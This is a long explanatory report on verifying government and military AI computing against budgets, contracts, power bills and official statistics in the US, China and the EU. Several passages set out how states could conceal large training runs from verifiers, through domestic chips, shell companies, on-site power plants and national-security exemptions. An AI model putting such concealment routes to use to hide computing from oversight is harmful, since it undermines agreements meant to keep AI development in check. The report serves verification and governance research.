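# Checking state-owned and military AI computing when commercial records are missing

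## How matching records works, and what it assumes about the owner

In AI governance, reconciliation means checking the computing work an owner declares against independent records of chips, electricity and spending, in order to find undeclared AI development. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a company that buys, houses and powers them leaves invoices, contracts, customs entries and utility bills. A government, an army or an intelligence service may leave few such records, or may control the offices that produce them.

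Some proposed AI rules depend on proving that banned work is not happening anywhere. Suppose states agreed that developers must stop building general-purpose systems and may build only narrow tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Inspectors could establish that the declared laboratories comply, but each state would still want assurance that the banned work is not being done on another large body of computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research and gives covert projects their own group, because parties to an agreement may continue prohibited development in secret. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an agreement's controls have to cover any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement.

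### An ordinary company

A hypothetical company has invoices for 12,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and a contract reselling 2,000 of them, so it holds 10,000. Those chips can supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year of 8,760 hours, and a cloud contract adds 5 million, for a maximum of 92.6 million. The company declares 60 million chip-hours of work, including everything it ran in the cloud, and 25 million idle chip-hours. That leaves 7.6 million chip-hours unexplained.

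Two equations describe the exercise, one for holdings and one for use:

> chips held = chips acquired − chips disposed of

> capacity × hours = declared work + idle time + remainder

Acquired chips include those the owner bought, made or leased from others, and disposals include scrapping chips and leasing them to others. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the use equation is meant to let the owner show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The owner keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the registry before the owner makes this case.

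Electricity bills can be used to check the declared hours. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing, estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the company's 10,000 chips would use about 123 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year of continuous full load. A bill for that amount would show that the declared idle hours were false. Suppose instead that the bill is for 98 GWh. The 55 million declared hours on the company's own chips would have used 77 GWh, which leaves 21. Idle machines might have used all of that, but the missing 7.6 million hours would need only about 11 GWh, so they could be hidden in it too. The bill can therefore rule out a large false declaration, but not one this small.

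### Units, and the size of a small gap

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication that AI models perform in vast numbers. FLOP measure total work, while FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures speed. One TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. Agreements could limit either total work or speed.

A reported computing speed means little without the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without sparsity the figure halves, so one EFLOPS takes about 1,010 H100s at 16 bits and about 505 at 8 bits. NVIDIA rates the same chip at 34 TFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, so one EFLOPS at that precision takes more than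 29,000 H100s. If a government reports its computing in EFLOPS without stating the precision, the number of chips this implies can vary nearly sixtyfold.

Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent for its own counts. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100s. For chips that cannot calculate at 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. The measure leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a cluster can do.

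Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's peak speed, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate and at 16 bits, the company's 7.6 million missing H100-hours yield about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The missing hours, 8 per cent of one mid-sized company's total, would therefore have been enough to train such a system.

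### Why the records count as evidence

A false figure in one party's records tends to conflict with another party's records, because the other party has little reason to change its books to match. A company could forge an invoice, but its supplier records the same sale as revenue and answers to its own shareholders for it. The utility wants payment for every kilowatt-hour. A tax office loses money on an invented expense, and an auditor risks penalties for approving one.

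American audit rules follow the same reasoning. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard set by the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, ranks information from a knowledgeable independent source above information from inside the company and requires auditors to resolve conflicts between sources. It also states that gathering more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor-quality evidence.

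The standard separates the claim that recorded assets exist from the claim that the record is complete. A verifier looking for hidden computing cares mainly about completeness. Checking that every machine in the owner's ledger is on its rack would not reveal a machine the owner never listed. The verifier has to start from someone else's records, such as a seller's deliveries or a utility's meter readings, and trace them to the owner. Losing the outside records is therefore worse for this purpose than losing the owner's.

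Researchers already do a loose version of this for companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing available to five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. This is easier because most known computing belongs to companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

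Even here the match is rough. Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers, and it can take weeks or months more before the chips are in use. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. About 1.1 million of the rest are listed under China as a group, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, this leaves room for hidden facilities. But Epoch AI thinks small cloud companies are probably the most important of the unlisted owners, and researchers' inability to name a chip's owner does not mean that someone has concealed the chip.

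### Undeclared use and undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, are reported truthfully and follow the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses. An owner can hide work inside a data centre that the verifier knows about, or on chips at sites unknown to the verifier. The use equation covers known sites. Unknown sites require the holdings equation, because any acquired chips that are not at a declared site must be somewhere else. A sensible violator would exploit the weaker check, so a scheme is only about as strong as that check. Small violations of both kinds could also add up to a large one.

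Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI needs by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Tracking a specialised resource lets a verifier leave unrelated activity alone, and bulky resources are harder to hide. High-end chips do fairly well on both measures, which is the reason for counting them rather than power or people. Algorithms and datasets take up almost no space. Generating electricity requires large plants, but nearly everything else uses electricity too. Water is a poor marker because some data centres use a great deal for cooling and others hardly any. Skilled researchers fall somewhere in the middle.

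Counting chips does not make their use easy to measure. A chip may do useful work at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. One method that Baker and colleagues propose converts declared operations into hours:

> chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes a high utilisation, so that an efficient owner cannot finish its declared work early and use the spare hours in secret. This makes honest but inefficient owners appear to have more unexplained hours than they do. If the invented company's chips really ran at 35 per cent of peak and the verifier assumed 50, its 60 million hours of declared work would count as only 42 million. The other 18 million would be treated as unexplained, an addition more than twice the size of the original gap. Baker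 and colleagues suggest assuming a rate that owners can achieve in practice and helping them to reach it, but they expect significant error to remain.

The scheme uses financial audits only as a supplement, because an organisation can forge documents, although forgery is harder where employees can report it.

### When one state stands behind several records

Suppose four record-keepers would each let a false figure pass half of the time. If they act independently, all four let it pass one time in sixteen. If a single ministry instructs all four, they effectively act as one office, so a verifier who collects all four documents learns little more than from the first.

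A state can have this power without owning the record-keepers. US securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and to compare recorded assets with existing ones at reasonable intervals, but *15 USC 78m* (OpenJurist's text, which matches the official version at GovInfo) makes an exception for national security. It removes the duty and any liability for anyone who cooperates with the head of a federal department under a specific written directive based on presidential authority. An American company's accounts could therefore lawfully misdescribe a secret computing project, though the exception is not evidence that any company's accounts do.

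Ownership can have the same effect. In China the state owns the main grid companies and controls the largest telecom operators, so it may control both the seller and the buyer of a data centre's electricity. The United States has smaller examples. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal laboratory with some of the country's largest supercomputers, gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

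States can also avoid creating the records. Wasil and colleagues list customs data, financial intelligence and energy monitoring among the methods that one country can use without another's consent, and they describe a way to evade each. Chips made domestically don't appear in customs data because they never cross a border, shell companies can disguise payments, and a data centre inside a power plant can hide its energy use. Most of this would be expensive or illegal for a private firm, but much of it is routine for a government with its own chip industry and power stations.

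Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes. They conclude that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing from outside, though it can learn broad facts such as the level of investment in chips and power. An outside verifier therefore has some hope of estimating how much computing a state has, but very little hope of estimating how the state uses it.

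### Four kinds of state computing

How much evidence survives depends on the ownership arrangement. With **government-owned machines**, such as those of a national laboratory or a military command, there are no shareholders, tax returns or company accounts. Suppliers still record their sales, a private utility sends bills, and the legislature approves a budget, though part of it may be secret. Chip makers seldom name government customers in their published revenue, so outsiders may be unable to identify a sale even if the total includes it. Even when the machines are public knowledge, it is hard to judge how they are used, because laboratories run conventional scientific simulations and AI on the same clusters.

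**Classified space in a commercial cloud** leaves much better records of holdings. Amazon and Microsoft both sell US agencies cloud services for secret data. The provider buys the chips, pays for the power and reports its total spending to investors. These records don't show who rented the machines, for how many hours or for what. Epoch AI assigns rented computing to the cloud company that owns it, so even exact ownership figures would not show a government's share.

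In a **state-directed network**, many bodies own the machines, and a government plans, monitors or schedules them. China's national integrated computing network is the leading example. Private members keep the same invoices and utility bills as any other company, and these are equally useful as evidence. However, the network's operator may hold the records of who used which machines, and a foreign verifier may be unable to get them. Adding an official total for the network to the companies' own figures could also count some machines twice. Computing attributed to a country does not necessarily belong to its government. Epoch's "China" category, for example, covers chips sold to companies based there, whoever owns those companies.

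**State-owned firms that publish accounts** leave the most records. The Chinese state controls China Mobile, but the company has shares listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, outside investors and audited statements of what it spends on equipment. Such statements rarely count chips, so a verifier still has to estimate the number from spending. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for computing that governments outside the United States support in the national interest. These projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, and Epoch finds that companies appear to own most of them. A verifier can treat all these corporate owners much like the invented company above, unless one of them sets aside a hall of machines for the army. The accounts would then still show the purchase, but not what the machines were used for.

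## What public budgets and contracts reveal about government computing

A government usually has to ask a legislature for money and publish at least part of the request. A verifier can try to find the sum meant for AI computing, divide it by the price of a chip, and compare the result with the computing the government declares. The estimate is much better if the records also include the number of chips, their model and their site. American records stop including these details at different stages, depending on the kind of spending. China publishes far less about its military budget, although some of its purchasing notices name the exact chip.

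### An American defence line

Spending on US military computing creates documents at several stages. The president sends Congress a request, Congress appropriates a sum, the Department of Defense assigns it to a programme, and a contracting office signs a contract or places an order under an existing one.

The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) has requested $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Congress has not yet voted on the request. The money would pay for government-owned computing, computing that contractors own and operate, regional centres at home and abroad, and containers of machines for use in the field. The description mentions graphics processing units (GPUs), the family to which most AI chips belong, but doesn't specify the number of chips, the model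 or any sites.

Secrecy does not obviously explain this, because the AI line is public and the same document gives quantities for missiles. For example, it requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 of the Army's PAC-3 interceptors, or about $4.3 million each, but no such price can be worked out for the AI line. A further $2.4 billion, for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", comes with a single vague sentence and a note that the details are at a higher classification.

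Even the total for AI computing is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" request for GPUs and for hardened data centres at several unnamed sites. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a smaller line that also has "sovereign" AI infrastructure in its name. The two larger sums probably overlap, since both are described as replacing scattered clusters with an integrated system that the government owns. The total is $46.0 billion if that sum includes the other two, or $79.7 billion if all three are separate.

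Congress may also refuse the money. The department sought the $46.0 billion as part of a $350 billion package through budget reconciliation, which lets a majority party pass a budget bill alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* predicted that Democrats would block any such bill if they won either house, and in November 2026 they won both. Months before the election, according to the magazine, a House resolution had offered only $60 billion of the $350 billion. The AI line is therefore better evidence of what the department wanted than of what it will have. If the package fails, the department could still buy some of the machines with ordinary funds, under headings that don't mention AI.

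Timing is another source of error. The department can generally commit procurement money over three years, and data centres take time to build, so a sum in the 2027 budget does not correspond to chips running in 2027.

The same government can publish much more about its civilian machines. NVIDIA has announced that Solstice, an Energy Department supercomputer, will have 100,000 of its Blackwell GPUs and that a second system, Equinox, will have 10,000. Both will be at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The announced speed is less useful. At 2,200 EFLOPS for the pair, it works out to 20,000 TFLOPS a chip, about ten times the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity, which suggests that NVIDIA calculated it using a lower precision, sparsity or both.

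### Intelligence spending

US intelligence agencies publish two budget totals and almost nothing else. The 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program, which serves policymakers, is $81.9 billion, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The request for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports operations in the field, is another $50.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The department states that all other figures remain secret.

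The law requires the president to disclose the total requested for the national programme, but the director need not disclose anything else about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. No statute required the government to publish the appropriated sum before 2007, and the government first disclosed the requested sum in 2011, according to ODNI.

A large change in a budget total does not show how much was spent on computing. Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* puts the one-year rise in the military programme at nearly $16.4 billion. At $40,000 for each installed chip, the increase would pay for about 410,000 chips, or for none if it all went on satellites and salaries. One per cent of the combined $131.9 billion would buy about 33,000 chips and 10 per cent about 330,000, and the public has no basis for choosing between those shares.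 A verifier should also avoid adding these totals to the defence budget, because it already includes much of the intelligence money under other headings.

### Cloud contracts and the orders under them

Agencies buy much of their classified computing as a service. They sign a framework contract that sets the terms and often a maximum value, then place task orders for what they need. Amazon Web Services (AWS) won the first large contract of this kind in 2013, a $600 million agreement with the CIA to serve all the intelligence agencies. It has since won places on the CIA's successor contract, C2E, and on the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

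The maximum value of a framework contract is a poor guide to how much computing the government is buying. The Pentagon's contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the department may never spend that much. Whatever it spends also covers storage, databases and ordinary office software. The task order is the document most likely to specify a quantity of AI computing, and for intelligence work it is normally secret. A cloud order also doesn't have to name a building, because the customer buys capacity in a "region", such as AWS's Secret-East, and the provider decides which machines to use.

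In mid-2026 AWS opened another service, Secret Cloud for Industry, to defence contractors. Contractors previously needed their own machine rooms for classified work, but they can now run it at Amazon's sites. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was the first to do so. Because the contractor is the customer, the government may pay for the computing as part of the price of an aircraft or a radar, and no budget line for computing would include it.

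Amazon also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. According to Amazon, an agency earns them by moving existing work to AWS and can do so under its current contract until October 2030. Federal civilian agencies have a similar $1 billion discount arrangement. Because of these offers, an agency can use more machine time than its payments suggest, so a verifier would underestimate its computing even with a perfect record of appropriations. The credits are probably a small part of the total, but large customers also negotiate private discounts, which have the same effect.

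Suppliers' announcements are sometimes more informative than the government's. AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal customers. It aims for 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across its Secret and Top Secret regions and GovCloud, its region for less sensitive government work. That would be enough to power about 930,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Amazon has also announced that it and NVIDIA will install 100,000 GPUs for government work at or above Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud standard for information classified Secret. The announcement does not include the agency, site, price or GPU model.

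If those 100,000 GPUs drew as much power as H100s, they would need about 140 megawatts, or 11 per cent of the 1.3 gigawatts. Newer models would need a larger share. The remaining power could be for GovCloud machines, Amazon's own Trainium chips or later additions. Still, a GPU count is far better evidence than a sum of money, and this one is public because a listed company wanted to advertise a sale. Outsiders can't rely on such announcements, because an agency can require its supplier to keep quiet and a company may announce more than it eventually builds.

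CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gave much less detail when it announced a classified cloud with the defence contractor Leidos in July 2026. The service would run in data centres that meet the government's rules for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms and buildings where staff handle intelligence. CoreWeave did not specify the number or model of chips, or the site, and said the scale would depend on "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities" (CoreWeave, 2026). Both companies are publicly traded, so CoreWeave's accounts should eventually include the cost of the chips, but the accounts need not list them separately from the chips it rents to AI developers.

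### Computing in exchange for land

The US Army has found a way to obtain computing without buying it. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre operator CyrusOne for exclusive negotiations over data centres on its bases. Carlyle's site would cover about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne's about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build and run the sites at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports 50-year leases and an expected investment of billions of dollars in each project.

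In return, the Army would receive a dedicated share of each centre's computing power, according to The Washington Times (2026) and Task & Purpose. The Air Force has a similar arrangement for its own land. It will accept cash, payment in kind or both, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*.

When rent is paid in computing, there may be no appropriation for a verifier to trace. The location is public, which is unusual for military computing, but the amount of computing is not. The Army's announcement gives the acreage but not the planned power or the Army's share of the machines. As a hypothetical example, if a campus had a gigawatt of capacity and the Army took 5 per cent, its share would be 50 megawatts, enough for about 36,000 H100s. A modest share of one large site could therefore provide as much computing as a purchase of well over $1 billion.

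In November the Army offered land at nine more bases, from Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State to Fort Bragg in North Carolina. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and that companies have until 18 January 2027 to apply. The Army prefers proposals that combine power plants and data centres. It will consider a power plant alone but rules out a data centre alone, according to the solicitation quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

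J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that the Army's first preference is for physically isolated campuses built for Top Secret work, followed by large commercial AI centres. This order matters because a commercial centre that lends the Army some machines is much easier to account for than an isolated Top Secret campus. However, J News Network is a small outlet and the only one to report the order.

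The power requirement could also remove the utility bill as a record. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that companies must generate their own electricity, so a data centre might never receive one. The bases seem likely to stay on the public grid, however, because each power plant must be able to restore electricity to its base within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for 14 days. A plant that also sold power to the grid would leave connection agreements and meter readings. The Army will consider gas turbines, which need a fuel supplier, as well as nuclear reactors and solar panels, which leave few or no regular records of fuel deliveries. Without a utility bill, the verifier would lose the most convenient independent record of consumption and would need other evidence, including satellite images of the power plant, which is hard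 to hide.

These projects also leave many ordinary business records, because the developers own the machines and have lenders, equipment suppliers and auditors. As with other rented computing, these records would cover the chips but not how they are used.

### Legal exemptions

Most of these gaps are lawful. Section 1708 of title 41 of the US Code, which covers public notice of federal purchases, exempts a purchase if the notice would reveal an agency's needs and so compromise national security. It also exempts orders, secret or not, under an existing task-order contract, which is how agencies buy cloud computing. Unclassified awards appear later in the government's spending database, which lists the supplier, the amount and a short description. Contracting rules keep an award out of the underlying data system if the required entries would be classified.

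China's Government Procurement Law similarly exempts purchases that involve national security and state secrets, and it leaves the rules for military buying to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The EU's AI Act places its main technical and reporting duties on companies that supply AI systems and models. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor's system can fall outside the Act just as an army's does. But if the contractor also sells the system to hospitals, the Act applies to that use. The Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. That duty depends on placing the model on the EU market, so an army that trained such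 a model only for its own secret use would probably never have to report it.

The EU's reporting rules for data centres concern physical sites, which could have made them more useful to a verifier, but they exclude centres that serve only defence and civil protection. Article 12 of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires other data centres to report their energy use and other figures every year if their computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts, roughly the power of 360 H100s with cooling included. A commercial centre with one military tenant must still report, but its figures would not separate that tenant from the others. The Commission's database releases only national and EU totals to the public.

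A missing entry under any of these laws may therefore mean either that a government bought nothing or that it bought something and used an exemption.

### China's defence budget

China announces its defence budget as a single total each March. For 2026 it is about 1.91 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion. A 2019 government white paper divided spending from 2010 to 2017 into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment took 41 per cent in 2017, but that category combined computers with ships and missiles. China publishes no counterpart to the $46.0 billion American line and no total for its intelligence services.

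China's official military spending total for 2024 was about $232 billion. Outside analysts mostly disagree about what this total omits. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles military spending for most countries, estimated $314 billion. Its method adds items that China funds elsewhere, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard and some military research (Tian and Su, *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, 2021). The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's armed forces put the figure between $330 billion and $450 billion.

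Some of the higher estimates of China's military spending also adjust for prices. *Keeping Up with the Pacing Threat* (Eaglen, 2024) estimates $711 billion for 2022, partly by valuing Chinese soldiers and equipment at closer to American costs. That may be reasonable for comparing armies, because a soldier's pay buys more in China. The same adjustment would be a mistake when estimating chips, because China has no such price advantage on imported Nvidia processors and may pay smugglers extra for them.

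None of these methods was designed to find computers. SIPRI's figure and the top of the Pentagon's range differ by $136 billion, enough to buy 3.4 million chips at $40,000 each. The analysts are not disagreeing about chips, but the uncertainty in the total is so much larger than any plausible computing programme that even a big one would not be visible in it.

### Chinese military purchasing notices

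The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its tenders and contract awards online, and these can be very specific. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, have collected them in bulk. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Much of that was for equipment such as autonomous vehicles and surveillance software, so the total can't be converted into a number of training chips.

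A CSET follow-up, *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), identified 97 individual AI chips in 24 public contracts. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the search found no orders for high-end Chinese-designed AI chips. The contracts are good evidence of where some military buyers got their chips, but they show almost nothing about how many those buyers had. Even if all 97 had been as fast as an H100, a generous assumption for 2020, they would have needed nearly nine years to supply the 7.6 million chip-hours that could train a leading model of 2024.

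Reuters found the same pattern after the United States restricted chip exports. In *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, Baptista (2024) reported more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had obtained Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The quantities were small. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with military ties, bought six, and an unnamed PLA body in the city of Wuxi sought three A100s and later one H100. Reuters could not determine who won the Wuxi contracts or what the chips were for, because military notices often leave out such details.

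For small purchases, these notices are more detailed than the American budget. A tender for six A100s gives the model and quantity, and often the buyer and price, while the $46.0 billion request gives only the money. But the notices are incomplete. A laboratory that wants a few processors may advertise publicly, but a military command building a secret cluster of 20,000 chips has strong reason not to. Researchers also find only the notices that match their search terms, and an order for "servers" could include AI chips without naming them. The total from these notices is therefore a minimum for what the military sought, and probably a very low one.

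CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied suppliers using a larger sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. A verifier could use such a list to decide whose chip purchases to examine, but not to work out how many chips the PLA uses.

Public access to this kind of record has shrunk. *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* (Wei 2023, Wall Street Journal) reported that Beijing had restricted foreign access to several Chinese databases after American institutes, including CSET, used open records to study its military technology. The sample of 2,857 shows that many notices remained available afterward. But if officials remove or restrict half of the notices, researchers will find half as many even if purchases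 stay the same. This makes comparisons between years unreliable, and finding no notice for a large cluster is only weak evidence that none exists. The restrictions are not evidence of a hidden cluster either, since a government may dislike foreign scrutiny of even its minor purchases.

### How many chips a billion dollars buys

If a budget lists $1 billion for "AI infrastructure" with no further detail, that money would buy 25,000 H100s at $40,000 each, including servers, networking and a share of the building. The AWS programme suggests a higher price for government work, about $54,000 per H100, based on $50 billion for capacity equal to about 930,000 H100s. This comparison is rough because the programme covers more than AI chips and will use newer chips, which do more work per watt.

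If a government rents chips instead of buying them, $1 billion pays for about 57,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, a low market rate. Large cloud companies charge more. The Register reported in January 2026 that Amazon had raised its price for reserved blocks of eight H200 chips to $39.80 an hour, or about $5 per chip. (The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.) A classified region probably costs even more. An infrastructure budget line may also be mostly land, power stations, software and staff, so the last column assumes that only a tenth of the money pays for computing.

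| How the government spends $1 billion | H100s if all of it is for computing | H100s if a tenth is |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $40,000 each | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Buys at $54,000 each | 18,500 | 1,850 |
| Rents for a year at $2 an hour | 57,000 | 5,700 |
| Rents for a year at $5 an hour | 23,000 | 2,300 |

The highest result is about 31 times the lowest. Uncertainty about what share of the money goes to computing accounts for a factor of ten, more than prices do. A verifier who wants a better estimate should therefore put more effort into finding out what the budget line covers than into refining the chip price. Whether the government buys or rents also matters, because rented chips go back after a year, while 25,000 purchased chips that last four years supply 100,000 chip-years if the owner can pay for the electricity.

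The same method gives between 85,000 and 1.15 million H100s for the $46.0 billion American request, assuming Congress provides all of it and the department buys the machines. Amazon's $1 billion in credits would pay for 200 million chip-hours at $5 each. That is enough to run about 5,300 chips continuously for the roughly four years the offer lasts, though agencies can spend the credits on other services.

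The bottom of the range matters most for a limit on AI development. Even 1,850 H100s supply about 16 million chip-hours in a year, enough to train a leading 2024 model twice. A single vague $1 billion line in a defence budget can therefore hide such a project, even if nine-tenths of the money is spent on something else.

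## What governments publish about national computing capacity

A budget line gives only a sum of money, so a verifier has to guess how many chips it bought. China also publishes the combined speed of the AI computing in the country and updates the figure several times a year. The United States publishes no such total, but it does publish the speeds of many machines at its national laboratories.

### China's network and its owners

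China's national integrated computing network is a project to let users in one region run work on machines in another. Most demand is in the eastern cities, where data centres are expensive to build, while the western provinces have land and energy but fewer customers. A state programme called "East Data, West Computing" therefore concentrates construction in eight hub regions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) lists them in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). Four are in heavily populated areas: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), by March 2026 the hubs had more than 80 per cent of China's "intelligent computing", the official term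 for computing suited to AI.

Owners of computing capacity in China include state-controlled telecom operators and private companies. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and also manages idle machines owned by others (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). Tencent, a private company, disclosed capital spending of 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and said it could not buy all the GPUs it wanted (杨, 2026, *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*).

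Local governments and the investment companies they own have also built AI centres. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, found that use of AI centres varied widely and that the value of these local projects in particular was still unproven. The national total combines the capacity of all such owners, and official announcements do not separate state machines from commercial ones.

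### What the monitoring platforms see

A monitoring platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen receives live data on the location, load and use of AI computing. Wang and Wu report that it covers ten clusters in the eight hubs and some machines elsewhere. In spring 2026 it monitored 1,370 EFLOPS of capacity, about 72 per cent of the national total.

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110 EFLOPS, or 7 per cent of the national total at the end of 2025. More than 20 organisations that schedule computing joined the platform in August 2026, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), but its name still describes it as a trial.

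MIIT's second system, the China Computing Power Platform, had linked ten provincial platforms by August 2025 and has since been extending to all 31 provincial-level regions. 林 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, lists the problems that prompted this expansion, including unclear counts of the country's computing resources and delayed monitoring. If the government lacked a full inventory, some errors in its totals are probably unintentional.

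Pengcheng's figures for each site's capacity and utilisation would give a verifier much of the use equation, though they probably wouldn't show what the machines were computing. The public sees only the totals, which a foreign government cannot check against the readings from individual sites.

### The official totals

The newest figure for China's AI computing capacity is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports this figure from a government press conference.

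| End of | National total (EFLOPS) | Body that published it | On the Pengcheng platform (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1,370 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration | 1,450 |
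| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | |

The June 2025 figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025), and MIIT's March figure comes from *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026). CGTN gives the March total in FP16 (16-bit arithmetic). *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) also gives the June 2026 total in FP16 and reports growth of 177 per cent in a year. That growth rate fits the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS, so that figure must also be in FP16. According to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), the National Data Administration also specified FP16 for July.

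Earlier figures aren't comparable with this series. MIIT put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), and the total six months later was nearly nine times as large. A switch from counting at 32 bits to counting at 16 probably explains most of the jump, because AI chips are often eight to sixteen times as fast at 16 bits. MIIT's 2023 plan equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. That is 0.2 EFLOPS each, about twice the machine's 64-bit peak, which suggests that MIIT was then counting at 32 bits. This explanation is an inference, and MIIT may have widened its coverage at the same time.

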